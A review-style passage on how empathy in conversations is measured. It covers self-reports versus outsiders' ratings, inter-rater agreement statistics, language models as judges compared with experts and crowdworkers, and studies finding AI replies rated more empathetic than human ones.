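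Feelings may show more clearly when the subject matters to the speaker. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' emotion labels against speakers' own labels. It measured agreement with the concordance correlation, which is like r but also penalises differences in level. The models could not predict how activated speakers felt (about 0) and predicted how pleasant the feeling was only moderately well (about 0.3). When the content was personally significant to the speaker, the correlation for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The study concerns emotion in general, but it may help explain why workers in *Empathic Conversations* seemed more empathetic when they could relate to the article. Another possible explanation is that their partners liked personal stories.

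### Flattering and careless answers

Most people would rather describe themselves as compassionate than indifferent. This lowers the correlation between self-reported and perceived empathy only if some people exaggerate more than others. *Empathic Conversations* acknowledges uncertainty about whether workers' reactions were natural or made up.

Carelessness is easier to check. Buechel and colleagues repeatedly split the scale's items into random halves and compared people's scores on the two halves. The average correlation was high, at 0.875 for empathy and 0.924 for distress. When two measures contain random error, the highest correlation they can be expected to reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Even if the partner's single rating had a reliability of only 0.5, a perfect underlying match would give a correlation of about √(0.875 × 0.5) = 0.66, far above the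 0.125 and 0.35 in the data. Random clicking alone probably cannot explain the gap.

The split-half test would miss people who ticked the same column for every item, because their answers look perfectly consistent. If most participants had done that, their empathy and distress scores would have been almost identical, but the two correlated at only 0.451. Some people surely answered carelessly, and the researchers removed 31 participants whose essays didn't follow the instructions. But carelessness doesn't seem common enough to explain most of the mismatch.

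### Different questions

The three ratings in *Empathic Conversations* also measure different things, so they can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Speakers reported their feelings about an article, outsiders looked for empathy with its victim, and partners answered a question that did not specify whom the empathy was for. Ben could honestly report little tenderness after reading about the flood, and Ana could still give him a 7 for comforting her about her sister in the message that two outsiders scored 1.

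This probably explains much of the mismatch in that dataset. Transfer experiments by Lahnala and colleagues offer some indirect support. Models predicting a broad rating of empathy, or a few coarse levels of it, never improved significantly when they were first trained on another empathy task.

But writers and outsiders disagree even when they answer the same question. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' labels for the emotions in their own texts with outsiders' labels. Both human outsiders and language models had significant trouble identifying the emotions the writers reported. Humans did better when they were demographically similar to the writer, and telling the models about the writer's demographics helped slightly. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) found a similar gap in written customer-service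 chats, where participants later labelled their own emotions. Their labels agreed best with outsiders' for gratitude, anger and neutral messages.

In the coaching experiment, too, participants and the judge rated nearly the same thing, whether the participant had shown understanding, but their ratings were unrelated. A difference in questions can hardly explain the mismatch. Participants probably misjudged themselves or gave answers that made them look good. The judge could instead have been badly wrong, but the human preferences make that less likely. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the speaker, the partner and outsiders the same question about the same chat, and also ask the speaker to guess the partner's answer.

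### Whose label is truer?

Researchers who build empathy datasets disagree about whether writers or outsiders should rate the writers' empathy. Buechel and colleagues consider outsiders' ratings a weak form of ground truth because only the writer experiences the empathy. They also note that the outsiders are often student assistants with a background in computer science. They accept that an average over several raters is more stable than a self-report, which reflects one person's use of the scale, so they had writers rate six words instead of one.

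Hasan and colleagues reviewed empathy datasets and counted 30 labelled by outsiders and 13 labelled by participants. Some of those 13 contain partners' ratings of each other, so fewer than 13 record how people rated their own empathy. They suggest that outsiders' labels may be more consistent, since models predict them better. In data from the same participants, the best correlation between models' predictions and writers' own scores for their essays was 0.563, compared with 0.708 for outsiders' scores for conversation turns.

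The comparison is unfair because there were 12,601 scored turns and at most 1,100 essays, and models usually improve with more data. The gap was also smaller the following year, when the baseline by Giorgi and colleagues reached 0.694 on turns and 0.629 on essays. Above all, a label can be easier to predict without being a better measure of feeling. Outsiders and the model both rely on the text, while writers base their scores partly on feelings they didn't express in it, which no model can predict from the text. Hasan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of label for the same data and testing the same model on each before drawing a conclusion.

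A developer who wants replies to come across as empathetic needs ratings from readers. Buechel and colleagues are right to ask writers about their own feelings, which outsiders can only guess.

### Correcting self-reports with a language model

Some researchers keep self-reports but correct the ones that look wrong. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each news essay and rate it on the six empathy words of the Batson scale. If the model's average differed from the writer's by more than a set threshold, they replaced the writer's score with the model's. The threshold could range from 0, which would replace every score that differed at all, to 6, which would replace none. Thresholds around 4, which change only extreme cases, gave the best results.

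They give two examples of scores they consider mislabelled. One essay expressed deep concern for the people and children affected, but its writer's self-rated empathy was 1.0. Llama 3 gave the essay 6.4 and GPT-4o gave it 6.08. Another essay described a mining disaster with little sign of empathy, but its writer's self-rating was 7.0, while the models gave it 1.83 and 1.67. To average 1.0 or 7.0, a writer has to give all six words the same extreme answer, which a careless person might do by ticking straight down a column. But the self-ratings could also be accurate. The first writer may have felt nothing and written what the task seemed to call for, and the second may have been deeply moved but written a dry summary.

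Correcting the training scores made a smaller model, RoBERTa, better at predicting empathy scores. Its best run reached a correlation of 0.648, against the earlier record of 0.629, although the median of five runs was 0.574. The researchers left the test scores uncorrected, so the model was predicting what writers had reported. The improvement suggests that some of the replaced scores were mistakes, but it doesn't prove it. A score that a writer reported honestly can also disrupt training if the essay shows no sign of it, and replacing that score could help just as much.

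Agreement between language models is weaker support. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 between Llama and GPT-4o, much higher than either model's agreement with the writers. But both models read the same essays and had no other knowledge of the writers' feelings, so they could agree and both be wrong. Three co-authors also compared the writer's score with the model's, without knowing which was which, for the 20 essays where the two differed most. The majority preferred the model's score for 18 of them. However, their instructions were to choose the score that best reflected the empathy *expressed* in the essay, so the result is weak evidence of what the writer felt.

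A corrected score therefore measures how empathetic the essay seems to a language model and is no longer a self-report. That may suit a developer who wants to predict perceived empathy, but in a study of felt empathy, correction removes the people whose feelings and words differ most. Correction could also affect some groups more than others, because Llama's agreement with the writers varied widely by race, age and income, and was negative for Hispanic or Latino writers. Attention checks would be a safer basis for correction, because they can identify a careless writer without assuming that people feel only what they express.

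## How far do raters agree, and do experts or language models do better?

Two raters gave Ben's last message a 1 and the third gave it a 4. If such splits are common, the averaged labels are a poor measure of how empathetic a message seems, so researchers usually report how much their raters agree. Counting identical scores would overstate agreement among raters who give almost everything a 1, because they would often match by chance.

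### Correcting for chance

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the ratings with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For scores on a numerical scale, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same message. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, regardless of message. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, about 0 if ratings of the same message differ as much as ratings of different messages, and negative if they differ more.

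Here is the calculation for Ana and Ben's four messages:

| Message | Ratings | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's opening question | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Ben on the waiting parents | 5, 4, 4 | 0.67 |
| Ana on her sister's house | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Ben on Ana's worry | 1, 1, 4 | 6 |

The calculation weights each message by its number of ratings and ignores the NA. The observed disagreement is therefore (3 × 0.67 + 3 × 6) / 11, or 1.82. The 11 ratings form 55 pairs with an average squared difference of 4.55, so alpha is 1 − 1.82/4.55 = 0.60.

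Small changes to the data can change alpha a lot. Deleting the third rater's 4 for Ben's last message would raise it to 0.96. Deleting the message about the waiting parents would lower it to −0.05, even though the raters nearly agreed on that message. It is the only message they all scored highly, and without it the scores vary too little for the raters to show much agreement.

Weighted kappa applies the same idea to two raters, and estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each score. The usual version squares the difference between scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kappa also falls when one rater scores consistently higher than the other, which a correlation ignores. If an outsider gives three replies 1, 2 and 3 and the daughter gives them 3, 4 and 5, kappa is only 0.25. Researchers often call values from 0.4 to 0.6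 moderate and higher ones substantial, though these cut-offs are arbitrary.

### Agreement in *Empathic Conversations*

The crowdworkers who scored turns for *Empathic Conversations* agreed least about empathy, with an alpha of 0.274. Alpha was 0.335 for self-disclosure, 0.389 for strength of emotion and 0.442 for whether the emotion was positive or negative. *Empathic Conversations* attributes the 0.442 to the articles, which were all about negative events. But that should lower alpha, if anything, because raters who nearly always answer "negative" will often agree by chance, and alpha discounts chance agreement. It seems more likely that raters agreed more because the question was simpler and had only three possible answers.

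Carelessness can't fully explain the low figure for empathy, since trained research assistants showed the same trend. Workers had different ideas of what empathy meant, and the researchers found it hard to write a description that all of them understood the same way.

Alpha also depends on how it is calculated, and the researchers computed it separately for each conversation and then averaged. If both speakers show little empathy throughout, the scores barely vary and alpha can be close to zero even when raters rarely differ by more than a point, as in the example without Ben's message about the parents. Ratings were indeed less consistent in conversations with very little empathy. For all four aspects together, the researchers report an alpha of 0.492, higher than the average for any one of them.

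They could raise all four alphas above 0.7 by filtering out ratings that deviated too far from the others and averaging differently. They call this common practice "alpha hacking" and let users of the data decide whether to do it. Their suspicion is reasonable, because removing ratings that disagree is bound to increase agreement. Removing a worker who clicked at random makes sense, but the same filter could also remove the 4 that one rater gave Ben in response to his kindness towards Ana.

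### What averaging buys

An average of several raters is more reliable than one rater, because their individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the improvement. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the reliability of an average of k raters is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With alpha as the estimate of ρ, three raters of empathy reach (3 × 0.274) / (1 + 2 × 0.274), or about 0.53. Ten would reach 0.79. A model's predictions can't be expected to correlate with a label more strongly than the square root of the label's reliability, which for three raters is about 0.73. Yet the correlation reported for RoBERTa was 0.771. The same calculation for the other aspects gives similar results:

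| Aspect | Alpha (one rater) | Reliability of three-rater average | Highest expected correlation | RoBERTa's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.274 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.771 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.335 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.769 |
| Emotion | 0.389 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.814 |
| Polarity | 0.442 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.812 |

RoBERTa had only about 4,000 turns to learn from, so it is unlikely to have predicted the raters' shared view almost perfectly on all four aspects. Probably either the ceilings are too low or the correlations are too high.

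The ceilings may be too low because alpha within conversations understates reliability. A single-rater reliability of 0.33 would raise the ceiling for empathy to 0.771, but only a perfect model would reach it. A very good model, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with an error-free score, would reach 0.771 only if the reliability were about 0.48. That is close to the overall alpha of 0.492, but the overall alpha covers four different questions and may not apply to empathy.

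The correlations may be too high because the researchers split turns at random into training and test sets, so turns from one conversation could end up in both. Those turns shared the same speakers, topic and three raters. If one rater was generous, every label in that conversation went up. The formula treats this as unpredictable error, but a model could learn it from the training turns and use it to predict the test labels. The researchers also reported the best of about three runs, which would inflate the result slightly.

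Both explanations are probably right. On new conversations, where this kind of leak is impossible, the best correlations in the two competitions were 0.708 and 0.694, below the ceiling of 0.73. But 0.708 is 97 per cent of that ceiling, which seems too close for a real system unless the true ceiling is higher. An alpha for empathy across all the conversations together would help settle this.

Researchers can also average ratings across messages. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares people's ratings of language models' behavior with those of LLM judges. For 300 single responses, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. They rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models. Ratings too noisy to identify the more empathetic of two replies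 may therefore still identify the more empathetic of two chatbots when averaged over enough replies.

Averaging only reduces errors that vary from rater to rater. If crowdworkers all give credit for good intentions, for example, so will their average.

### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* tests whether other raters do better, using 50 conversations from each of four datasets. In all 200 conversations, one person supports another who has a problem. Each dataset came with ratings from crowdworkers and its own questions, 21 in total across the four.

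| Dataset | Conversations | Questions | Crowdworkers per conversation | Average kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats about an emotional situation | 3 | 2 | 0.41 |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post and one reply | 3 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Perceived Empathy | A spoken account of a personal situation and one written reply | 9 | 2 to 4 | 0.60 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about problems at work | 6 | 2 to 11 | 0.55 |

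Three experts, who all co-authored the paper, answered all the questions independently. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions. Their prompt included advice on good support, such as acknowledging feelings before trying to solve the problem, and three examples that experts had scored. The main results use Gemini's ratings.

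| Raters compared | Median kappa over 21 questions |
|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.58 |
| Gemini and the median of the experts | 0.60 |
| Crowdworkers' average and the median of the experts | 0.33 |

The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but its results for the individual questions have a median of 0.33.

Gemini's 0.60 is its agreement with the median of three experts, which is steadier than one expert's rating and so easier to agree with. It therefore does not show that Gemini did better than an expert. By the logic of the Spearman-Brown formula, a fourth expert as good as the other three would reach about 0.68 against that median. A supplementary table also gives lower figures for the models, with a median kappa over the 21 questions of 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Gemini and Claude come close to the experts, but GPT-4o is clearly worse.

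The models also had an advantage over the crowdworkers, because the scored examples showed them how the experts used each scale. But EPITOME's crowdworkers had up to an hour of training, and they still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, even on a question as simple as whether a reply explores the other person's experiences. Averaging the crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap either, which suggests that crowdworkers share a different standard from the experts.

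### Questions that raters can and can't answer reliably

Agreement depended heavily on the question. These are ten of the 21:

| Question | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Turns the conversation to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
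| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrates understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validates emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicates understanding (EPITOME's interpretations) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less about whether a reply showed understanding, which is arguably more central to empathy. Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with one another. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between the experts' kappas with one another and their kappas with Gemini was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for their kappas with the crowd.

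All three models were poor at recognising dismissive replies, and crowdworkers often disagreed with the experts about them. In one chat, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One of four crowdworkers agreed, and the others said that it validated emotions, encouraged elaboration or showed understanding. In 48 per cent of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, though the crowdworkers were not necessarily wrong.

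GPT-4o, the judge in the coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues, had a kappa with the experts of only 0.11 on this question (supplementary table). That experiment's scores for dismissing emotions are therefore less trustworthy than its overall scores, which people's preferences supported.

Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They found strong communication of understanding in half of the EPITOME replies, while the experts found it in a fifth. The crowdworker rated one reply, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", as strong exploration, but the experts rated it as weak because it sent the person elsewhere for support.

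For eight of the nine ratings in the Perceived Empathy data, the other ratings accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation. Experts who thought a reply would make someone feel understood nearly always thought it would also make them feel validated, accepted and seen. The three Empathetic Dialogues questions overlapped to the same degree. Reported gains on all of these scales may therefore be one improvement counted several times.

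### Which raters match the recipient?

In the Perceived Empathy data, the people who had described their problems also rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. Their ratings agreed more closely with the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11).

The researchers suspect this is partly an artefact. The recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and crowdworkers were generous too, perhaps because neither group wanted to seem harsh. Kappa is lower when one rater scores consistently lower than another, so the stricter experts would have a lower kappa with the recipients even if both ranked the replies in the same order. Comparing the rankings would show how much of the gap comes from strictness.

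Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, argues in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* that communicating empathy is a skill, and that people who haven't learned its patterns can't truly recognise it in conversations. This case for experts makes sense if the aim is to train counsellors, since a supervisor needs to know whether a trainee asked an open question or gave advice too soon.

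For perceived empathy, though, the recipient's rating is still the better standard, even if some recipients are too polite to say they felt misunderstood. The crowd's 0.33 is also low, so experts and crowd raters are both weak substitutes for asking the recipient. Gemini was compared with experts, so its good results don't show that it can predict how recipients feel.

### Why earlier models seemed worse

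Two studies from 2024 found that language models rated empathy poorly when researchers only gave them instructions. Xu and Jiang asked GPT-4 to score Reddit replies on EPITOME's three components. It gave the same score as the human annotator 65 per cent of the time, and its macro F1 was 45 per cent. F1 combines how often a model is right when it uses a label with the share of true cases of that label it finds. Macro F1 is the average across labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Giving GPT-4 an example of each score did not improve accuracy. Flan-T5, an older model that Xu and Jiang trained on the labelled replies, reached 89 per cent accuracy and a macro F1 of 77 per cent.

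Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scoring with Large Language Models*, asked four OpenAI models to rate replies as bad, okay or good. The models matched the human ratings 39 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. After further training on such ratings, the best model reached 55 per cent.

Better models explain only part of the later success. GPT-4o was one of the weakest models in the test by Xie and colleagues and the weakest of the three models later compared with experts, yet it did moderately well in that comparison. Prompts had also become more detailed, from two sentences of instructions in the test by Xie and colleagues to several pages in the later work. But Xu and Jiang provided definitions and examples, so a lack of detail in the prompt can't explain their result.

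The human ratings used for comparison probably made a large difference. Xu and Jiang compared GPT-4 with the original EPITOME labels, each of which came from a single annotator. The later study compared Gemini with both those labels and the experts:

| EPITOME component | Gemini and the original labels | Gemini and the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Interpretations | 0.31 | 0.59 |
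| Explorations | 0.31 | 0.76 |

On two of the three components, whether GPT-4's ratings look poor or good depends on the standard they are compared with. The choice of standard may also explain some of Flan-T5's lead, because training on the original labels could teach a model the annotators' habits, including ones that experts would call mistakes. For emotional reactions, however, the standard made almost no difference, so some of GPT-4's errors were probably real.

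The choice of statistic makes such comparisons harder. F1 counts a score one point off as completely wrong, so a longer scale produces lower values. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, the F1 between one expert and the crowd was 16 per cent when they rated how accepted a reply would make someone feel on a seven-point scale. After the researchers split the scale into low and high, F1 averaged 68 per cent and ranged from 45 to 95 per cent depending on where they split it.

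### What agreement can hide about LLM judges

Language models often agree with one another. The three that rated the 200 conversations had a median alpha of 0.60, slightly above the experts' 0.55. But models can make the same mistakes, as all three did when rating dismissive replies.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a larger gap in a different field. When rating how comprehensive pieces of legal reasoning were, three LLM judges had an alpha of 0.41 and three human annotators had an alpha of 0.09. Each judge's rank correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33, and the researchers conclude that the judges consistently followed a pattern of their own rather than human judgement. That may be too harsh, because an alpha of 0.09 gives the average of three people a reliability of about 0.23, so even a perfect judge would have an expected correlation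 of only about 0.48.

A judge can also be systematically strict or lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that language models differ widely in severity, much as untrained human raters do. Providers can change a model without notice or withdraw it mid-study. The usual agreement statistics detect neither problem. Severity matters less if one judge scores all the chatbots in a comparison, but it can invalidate comparisons between studies that used different judges or different versions of the same judge.

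A language model's reliability as a judge can depend on which model it is judging. *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese conversations about illness, found that Gemini's judgements of smaller models aligned well with people's, but that Gemini had clear limitations in judging GPT, a model of similar or greater ability. If this problem is general, language models will be least reliable as judges of the newest chatbots.

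Judges may also reward empty phrases. In *EMPA*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) replaced 98 replies with hollow ones, such as emotional platitudes and motivational slogans. In their results table, a judge without detailed criteria gave the hollow replies higher scores on average and marked down only 25.5 per cent of them. A judge with criteria that penalised empty phrases marked down 85.9 per cent. The evidence is weak because the paper's text attributes the first result to a different measure, the strength of a reply's effect regardless of its direction. The researchers also wrote the hollow replies to be worse, and the test doesn't show whether recipients would have agreed.

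It is sensible to test several language models against human ratings before choosing one as a judge, though the test is only as reliable as those ratings. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compared five candidates this way and chose GPT-4o to score counselling replies from 1 to 5.

### Error, or different readers?

The Spearman-Brown formula treats disagreement between raters as error around a true score. Sometimes it is error, because raters get tired, skip instructions and misread messages. Some raters improve with training. Trained annotators have reached an alpha of 0.73 on verbal person-centredness, another measure of supportive communication.

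Disagreement can also reflect real differences between readers. Zhang and colleagues invented characters for their tests, including a 23-year-old woman who has left her job to prepare for a graduate entrance exam. She hates hearing "It's fine if you don't get in" because it belittles a goal she has given up so much for. Another candidate might find the same sentence a relief. Raters who imagined these two readers would judge the sentence differently, and both could be right.

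In a small pilot, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to study such a character and then judge each reply as if they were that person. The annotators disagreed substantially and had particular trouble with unfamiliar lives, such as those of elite climbers or people with rare diseases, and with extreme states such as profound self-loathing, where they relied on stereotypes. The researchers conclude that empathy has no single ground truth. But they also report that annotators' moods affected the ratings and that individual annotators drifted over time, both of which are ordinary measurement error. The pilot is better evidence that outsiders struggle to judge replies as a recipient would than that recipients themselves differ in what they find empathic.

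Raters who were close or shared a language did not consistently agree in *Can Machines Resonate with Humans?* (Manzoor, Wang and colleagues, 2024), although people with similar backgrounds might be expected to agree more if readers bring their own experience to a text. Eight people read summaries of ten pairs of personal stories and rated how much the two narrators would empathise with each other. Their ratings had an alpha of 0.114. Two sisters from Pakistan reached 0.773, but two Chinese friends scored −0.152 and four Urdu-speaking colleagues 0.026. The sisters' result comes from one pair of people and ten pairs of stories, and it fell to 0.486 when they read the full stories.

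Manzoor and colleagues then had four native Urdu speakers rate 300 pairs of stories in Urdu. Alpha for empathy rose to 0.392. People may agree more about stories from their own culture, or these stories may have been easier to rate because GPT-4o wrote them with set degrees of similarity. The researchers describe disagreement as independent of cultural background in their abstract, but write in their analysis that background matters. Neither conclusion is secure with so few raters, and the task concerns similarity between stories rather than empathy in a reply.

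The researchers also blame disagreement among raters for a training failure. After they fine-tuned all of Llama 3's parameters on the English ratings, the model gave almost the same probabilities for every pair of stories. It had learned only how common each score was. But lighter fine-tuning on the same ratings reached a correlation of 0.307 on new pairs, and GPT-4o reached 0.442 with no fine-tuning. The ratings must have contained something to learn, so the training method probably contributed to the failure too.

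Researchers could separate noise from real differences between raters by asking the same people to rate the same messages again a few weeks later. If the rater who gave Ben a 4 changed it to a 1, the original score was probably noise, and more raters would help. If the rater gave it a 4 again, and did the same for other messages that comforted the chat partner, averaging the ratings would hide a consistent difference between readers. It would then be better to keep the individual ratings and predict how different people will perceive a message.

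## Are language models already perceived as more empathetic than people?

When readers don't know who wrote a reply, they usually find language models' replies more empathetic than people's. The models' lead shrinks when readers know the source, and it can reverse in live conversations. When people choose in advance whom to hear from, they choose a human somewhat more often than an AI.

### Blind ratings of single replies

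For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues collected replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Twenty-seven freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies. They were asked to write as a close friend and give the best empathic response they could. Three language models answered all 101 posts. 500 people recruited through Prolific each rated a few replies from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them.

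| Writer | Average empathy rating | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 3.71 | 234 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.18 | 234 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.14 | 147 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.20 | 166 |

The models' lead is between 0.37 and 0.45 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one only about 60 per cent of the time. Length can't explain the lead, because Llama's replies were more than a third shorter than the freelancers'. The researchers couldn't rule out that a few freelancers had used AI, which would probably have made the gap look smaller.

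Other studies with this design had the same result. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) had already reported it for GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field, with support from a separate paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, the pooled lead for AI was 0.54 standard deviations across 19 effect sizes, all in AI's favour. The APS Observer's *Teaching* column notes that the most common design in the review had independent raters score replies to short descriptions of someone's trouble. Pooling such studies makes the result more certain for that design, but can't show what happens in a conversation.

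Chatbots' lead in perceived empathy looks larger in medicine. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies, 13 of which favoured a chatbot. They could pool data from 13 of the 15, and the average lead was 0.87 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). Another meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found a lead of 1.02 standard deviations, but from only four studies.

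Results varied widely across the studies that Howcroft and colleagues pooled, from −0.99, where dermatologists outscored GPT-3.5, to 2.08 for answers to patients' complaints. The only study to use a validated empathy questionnaire found a lead of just 0.15 for the language model. Observers did the rating in all 15 studies, so no patient judged the answer to their own question.

### The template

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that readers like the models' replies because the models have learned a popular template. They divided the replies into ten "tactics", such as validating feelings or giving advice, and looked for common sequences. This invented reply to the daughter whose father died follows the template:

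| Text | Tactic |
|---|---|
| I'm so sorry about your father. | Emotional expression (X) |
| You keep going back to the month when you didn't visit, | Paraphrasing (P) |
| and anyone in your place would. | Validation (V) |
| You could try writing him a letter. | Advice (A) |
| Many people find that it eases the guilt. | Information (I) |
| You were a loving daughter. | Empowerment (E) |

The researchers write the opening as `X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. A question mark makes an item optional, brackets match any one of the letters inside, and a plus sign means one or more in a row. After the opening, the reply alternates between encouragement and more advice, information or paraphrasing. The encouragement can include reappraisal (R), or offering a different way to see the situation.

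The template matched 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies, depending on the model, and 40 per cent of the freelancers'. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 other Reddit posts, comparing replies from newer versions of the models with the most popular comment of at least 100 words under each post. It matched 60 to 83 per cent of the models' replies and 6 per cent of the comments.

The template is loose, though. It allows seven of the ten tactics in a fairly flexible order and leaves out personal stories, questions and offers of personal help. None of the models' replies to the first 101 posts contained a personal story, whereas 17 per cent of the freelancers' replies and 68 per cent of the Reddit comments did. Much of the difference may therefore come from what the models leave out.

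The study doesn't show that the template causes the high ratings. The freelancers paraphrased in 91 per cent of their replies and gave advice in 89 per cent, nearly as often as the models, but readers still rated their replies lower. Researchers could test whether the template matters by editing human replies to fit it and seeing whether blind ratings rise.

The psychologist Mark Thornton offers a related explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. He compares a model's reply to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. A model trained on many human attempts at comfort might similarly average out individual clumsiness. This fits the uniformity of the replies, but it is only an analogy, and it doesn't show whether a reply that suits the average reader also suits a particular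 person in trouble.

### What a label changes

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, tested whether readers still rate a model's replies as more compassionate when they know a model wrote them. Outside readers saw a short account of someone's experience with two replies, one from a person and one from GPT-4, and rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5. The researchers told a random half of the readers who had written each reply. In one experiment, the human writers were five laypeople, chosen from ten for the compassion of their replies. In another, they were five trained crisis-line volunteers.

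| Human writers | GPT-4's lead, source hidden | GPT-4's lead, source shown |
|---|---|---|
| Selected laypeople | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Disclosure removed more than half of the lead, but GPT-4 stayed ahead. The volunteers' training doesn't seem to have helped them, since readers in a separate comparison found their replies no more compassionate than the laypeople's. But the volunteers normally support callers by telephone rather than in writing.

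Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had recipients rather than outsiders judge the replies. Participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, with its source labelled correctly or incorrectly. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but labelling a reply as AI made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, these effects roughly cancelled out, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that participants felt equally heard by either source.

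*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, and only the stated author varied. People found the same kind of reply more empathetic when they thought a human had written it, and this held across different models and reply lengths.

Labelling advice as the work of a human and an AI can lower its perceived empathy about as much as labelling it as the work of an AI alone. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice labelled "human" 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic than advice labelled "AI", and 0.26 more than advice labelled "human + AI". The label didn't affect how easy they found the advice to understand, so they weren't rating AI-labelled advice lower on every measure.

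The reason the label matters is less certain. Readers may distrust technology in general, or they may discount kind words from something they believe cannot care. Another proposal is that people value empathy because it takes effort from the other person. The simplest version of that idea fits poorly with the choice experiments below, in which participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans.

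### Rating AI higher but choosing a human

In most of these studies the researchers decided whose reply a participant would see, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between a human and an AI. In the first three experiments, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. In the fourth, participants described six experiences of their own, chose a source for each, and later received replies to up to two of them.

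| Experiment | Participants | Choices of a human | AI's lead in empathy ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations, replies by research assistants | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2. The same, with students as participants | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3. Imagined situations, selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

(The first experiment's figure combines empathy with feelings such as comfort and connection.)

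The preference for humans is consistent but modest. In the first and fourth experiments, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. Cameron said in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that heavy users of AI don't seem keener on it as a source of empathy.

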